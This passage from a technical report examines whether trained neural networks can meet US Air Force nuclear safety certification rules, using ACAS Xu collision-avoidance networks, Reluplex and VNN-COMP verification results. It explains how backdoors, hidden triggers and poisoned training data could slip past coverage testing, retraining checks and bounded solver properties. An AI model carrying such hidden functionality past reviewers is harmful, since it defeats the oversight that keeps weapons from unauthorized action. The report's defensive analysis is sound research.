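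| There are no global variables (8.15.2) | Without meaning | The code can avoid them, but each unit still depends on every unit in the previous layer |
| There is no unused code (8.15.1) | Without meaning | A single test runs every statement |
| Recompiled software matches the delivered software (4.6.2) | Satisfied by the code, unsatisfied by the weights | The weights have no source code to recompile |
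| Signals occur only if all preconditions hold (8.11.6) | Unsatisfied without a proof or outside checks | Reviewers cannot find the preconditions in the weights |
| Software performs authorized functions "and nothing else" (4.6.4) | Unsatisfied | Reviewers would need a complete specification and a proof |

Some of the satisfied rows depend on the network being small. Paragraph 8.16.2 prohibits assigning processors while the software runs and using any algorithm with random execution. A large model could therefore fail if it shares its work among many processors or picks its words at random.

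The single-purpose rule helps reviewers because every line of a small component should have a reason they can check. A developer might argue that the whole network is one component with a single purpose, but that would not give reviewers a reason for each of its 13,305 numbers.

The lookup table was not easy to read either, but each entry gives the scores for one situation, and a reviewer can recalculate any entry. Changing an entry affects only situations close to it, whereas changing a single network weight can alter the scores over a large part of the input space.

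### Why coverage testing finds nothing

Coverage testing exposes the extra branch in the plain and locked interlocks because no ordinary message makes that branch run. A network's code is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies ReLU. A single test runs the whole loop and uses every weight except those multiplied by zero.

If a developer rewrote the plain interlock as a network, the units that compare the message with the fixed string would run on every message. A coverage tool would therefore report 100% coverage, even though those units would almost always contribute nothing to the answer.

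A more suitable tool could record which units always output zero during testing. It would probably flag the unit that recognises the fixed string in this hand-built network. In a trained network, though, a trigger may depend on an unusual combination of units that are each active on ordinary inputs. Testers cannot try every combination, because 300 units that can each be on or off have 2^300 possible patterns, or about 10^90.

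### Retraining compared with recompiling

Reviewers finish a cross-check analysis by recompiling the source code and comparing the result with the delivered software. The closest equivalent for a network is to repeat the training with the same data, code, random seed and order of calculations. For networks as small as these, a reviewer could probably do this on one processor and get identical weights, but this is harder for large models trained on varied hardware.

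*Reproducible training* of this kind would catch a developer who edited the weights after training or delivered a different network. It would also fit the manual's recommendation that software be reproducible during compilation (9.2).

Retraining a network to check its weights would not give reviewers anything equivalent to source code. Reviewers who recompile a program and get a match can read its source code to find out what it does. If retrained weights match, they have the training data and procedure, but no description of how the network will behave on other inputs. Someone may also have tampered with the data to plant a backdoor, which retraining would reproduce even if done correctly.

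ACAS Xu is an unusually favourable case because the lookup table specifies the intended answers. A reviewer could check the network against every entry, but that would leave the inputs between entries unchecked. The network is also only an approximation of the table.

Correcting a network also takes more work than correcting code. A programmer can often fix a fault by changing a few lines, and reviewers can concentrate on the effects of that change. Retraining generally changes weights throughout the network, so reviewers would have to repeat any proof about the old version.

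### How a solver checks a network

The best reply to these failures is that reviewers may not need to read the weights if they can prove what the network does. Builders can supply such proofs for ordinary programs, and specialised solvers can produce them for some networks.

The user gives the solver a range for each input and a condition that the outputs must meet throughout those ranges. The solver searches for a counterexample, an input within the ranges for which the condition fails. If it finds one, anyone can check it by running the network. If it rules out every possibility, the condition holds.

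The method of Katz and colleagues relies on each ReLU unit having only two modes, on (it passes on its weighted sum) and off (it outputs zero). If the solver fixes which units are on and which are off, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic. The *simplex method*, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, can then find a counterexample or show that none exists. Trying all 2^300 patterns this way would be hopeless, so their solver, Reluplex, avoids most of them:

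1. It starts with values that may violate the ReLU rule at some units, and repairs the violations one at a time.
2. It calculates the range of each unit's sum. If the sum cannot be negative for any permitted input, the unit is always on, and the solver does not have to consider the other case.
3. If it has had to repair a unit five times, it splits the problem into one case with the unit on and one with it off.

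Katz and colleagues describe a network with one input x and two hidden units, whose output always equals x. Suppose the units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the output is the first minus the second. If x is between 0 and 1, the ranges determine which case applies to each unit, so neither needs splitting. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to determine the cases for all the others.

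The problem is still intractable in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved it NP-complete by translating 3-CNF formulas into networks. For a condition that requires at least one of a, b and c to be 1, the network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)), which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The network sums these results, and the total equals the number of conditions exactly when the formula is satisfied. Further units exclude inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. A solver that was fast on every network would therefore also quickly find triggers in arbitrary circuits.

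### What the solvers found

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties on the ACAS Xu networks. They proved for 42 networks that an aircraft never gets the advisory "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an intruder directly ahead. They proved another property, about distant, slow intruders, for 41 networks in about four and a half days of computing, and ran out of time on the other four.

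One of the counterexamples revealed a real defect. When the previous advice was "weak left" and the vertical separation was large, the network should have repeated that advice or reported "clear of conflict". The solver found an input on which it did neither and disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown a similar discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the property too strict.

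Solvers have improved greatly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of about two minutes per query. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

Passing such tests does not make the aircraft safe, because each query covers a single decision and a collision depends on a sequence of decisions and on how both aircraft move. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved that the networks prevent all collisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, then analysed whole encounters and found the early networks unsafe, even with assumptions as generous as perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice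 and an intruder that flies straight.

The problem is not inherent in neural networks. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified safety over whole encounters for two simplified open-source systems based on early versions of the ACAS X family.

### Larger networks and wrong answers

The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties for it, but each concerned limited changes to the pixels of one picture. The same tool settled only 38 of 60 queries about much smaller image classifiers, though those queries were chosen partly for their difficulty.

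The competition also included small versions of the transformer, the architecture behind language models. These had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. The test's designers had removed most of the queries with known counterexamples, and they warn that the test may not expose a tool that wrongly reports proofs.

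A solver that misses a counterexample could lead a certifying authority to approve a backdoor. Ladner and colleagues found that eight of the 13 tools gave incorrect answers or reported counterexamples without supplying them. One test deliberately included counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary search methods. On its 60 queries, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, proved 14 properties and gave one incorrect answer.

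Rounding is another source of error. Many solvers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the delivered network rounds each result. An input close to the boundary of a property can therefore pass on one implementation and fail on another. To guarantee a property of the weapon's software, a reviewer would need a proof that covers rounding on the weapon's processor.

Reviewers could rely less on the solver if it produced a proof that a small, separate checker could verify, as formal verification of ordinary code already does. Researchers are working on such proofs for networks, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them in the competition as a longer-term goal.

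### Why "no hidden functionality" is hard to specify

Solvers check properties over bounded sets of inputs, and hidden functionality can be outside those bounds. One ACAS Xu property forbids the network from advising "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, high speeds and about one in 7,900 of the possible combinations of the two angles. A network deliberately built to misbehave at 1,900 feet could still satisfy this property.

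A specification can rule out all hidden functionality only if it gives the acceptable outputs for every input. The lookup table nearly does this for ACAS Xu. But the networks do not match the table exactly, so the specification has to allow some differences, and a saboteur could hide harmful advice among them.

Image classifiers usually have no such table. The standard property is that small changes to a picture do not change its label, which compares the network's outputs only with each other. Like some of the backdoored models in TrojAI, a classifier could misread any traffic sign carrying a certain coloured polygon. It could still satisfy this property around every ordinary picture, because adding the polygon changes some pixels by much more than the property allows.

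The interlock has a complete specification, so a developer who trained a network to do its job could try to prove that the network always meets that specification. If the network contained the locked interlock's extra branch, the solver would probably run out of time, because it would in effect have to invert the one-way function. A reviewer could reject every network on which the solver times out, which would keep out the backdoor but also many networks without one. For a task this simple, writing and certifying the clean interlock would be easier.

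### Alternatives to certifying the network

A program office could keep networks out of the Critical Signal path. The Department of the Air Force already describes such a separation for ordinary software that developers update often without certifying each update (A2.5). That software must not send data or commands to nuclear critical software. It can receive status information through a one-way connection, but it cannot decrypt Critical Signals. The same separation would prevent a network from issuing or altering a Critical Signal, whatever its weights contained.

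The Air Force treats an authorized person's action as the start of a Critical Signal, so it does not require nuclear safety design certification for aircraft mission planning software (3.1.5.6.2). The operator establishes human intent by entering the targeting data. A network that helped prepare those data could therefore be outside these rules and still influence what the operator enters.

Designers could also let the network contribute to a decision but surround it with reviewable checks. The manual suggests a similar design for unreliable software, in which a small device listens for a regular "keep alive" message and deactivates all critical functions if the message stops (7.3.4). The device does only this, so reviewers can examine it thoroughly.

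For the interlock, ordinary code could check the two consents, and the network could be allowed only to block the release. Hidden functionality in the network could then block an authorized release, which the Air Force generally regards as a reliability problem, but could not cause an unauthorized one. The Safing Command needs the opposite arrangement, in which the network can request that the weapon be made safe but cannot prevent it. These designs work only if a wrongly blocked release or an unnecessary Safing Command is tolerable.

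*Safety nets* apply the idea to collision avoidance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how a verification tool divides the input space into boxes and checks whether the network's possible advice in each box agrees with the lookup table. In flight, a check module determines whether the current input falls in a stored box. If it does, the module returns the table's advice, and otherwise it runs the network. If the stored boxes include every one where the tool could not confirm agreement, the network is never used in those cases. In an earlier study, the network took up most of the memory, which suggests that the stored boxes were compact. But the method requires a table that already gives the right answers.

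Developers could also try to extract a readable program from the network. A ReLU network can always be translated exactly, because each pattern of on and off units defines a region of inputs where the outputs follow a linear formula, and a program could list every region with its formula. Each line would be simple, but there could be an enormous number of them, and reading them would not show why the network behaves that way. Interpretability researchers cannot yet reliably explain this either.

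An approximate translation of a network can be much shorter than an exact one. One VNN-COMP test concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Researchers had approximated the network with a set of linear formulas, and solvers checked whether it stayed within a stated margin of them. Nine solvers settled all 60 queries, proving 59 and refuting one. The network had about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs, so the result is encouraging for small control tasks but provides little evidence about networks that process text.

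If an extracted program performs well enough, the developer should deliver it instead of the network. Any hidden functionality the extraction missed would then be gone, and reviewers could read any that it copied. If the network stays in the weapon and the extracted program is used only to explain it, the network could contain a backdoor that the program lacks. The Air Force does not let reviewers rely on models and documentation alone, and the same limit would apply to an extracted program used this way.

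### Official US positions on AI in such software

The Air Force's 2025 and 2026 nuclear safety documents described earlier do not state a position on trained networks, but the planned new edition of DAFMAN 91-119 could.

The US Department of Defense has issued guidance on AI as a programming tool. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed the guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" on August 31, 2026, and that it took effect on September 8.

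Using AI to write code raises a different issue from putting a neural network into a weapon. If an AI model writes an interlock in C, reviewers can read, trace and recompile the code like any other program. Cross-check analysis already allows for a malicious author, so it does not depend on trusting the model.

The Air Force also wants a single AI interface to nuclear missile maintenance data now scattered across 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*. An interface that only retrieves records would probably be outside the Critical Signal path, but technicians could still act on a wrong answer.
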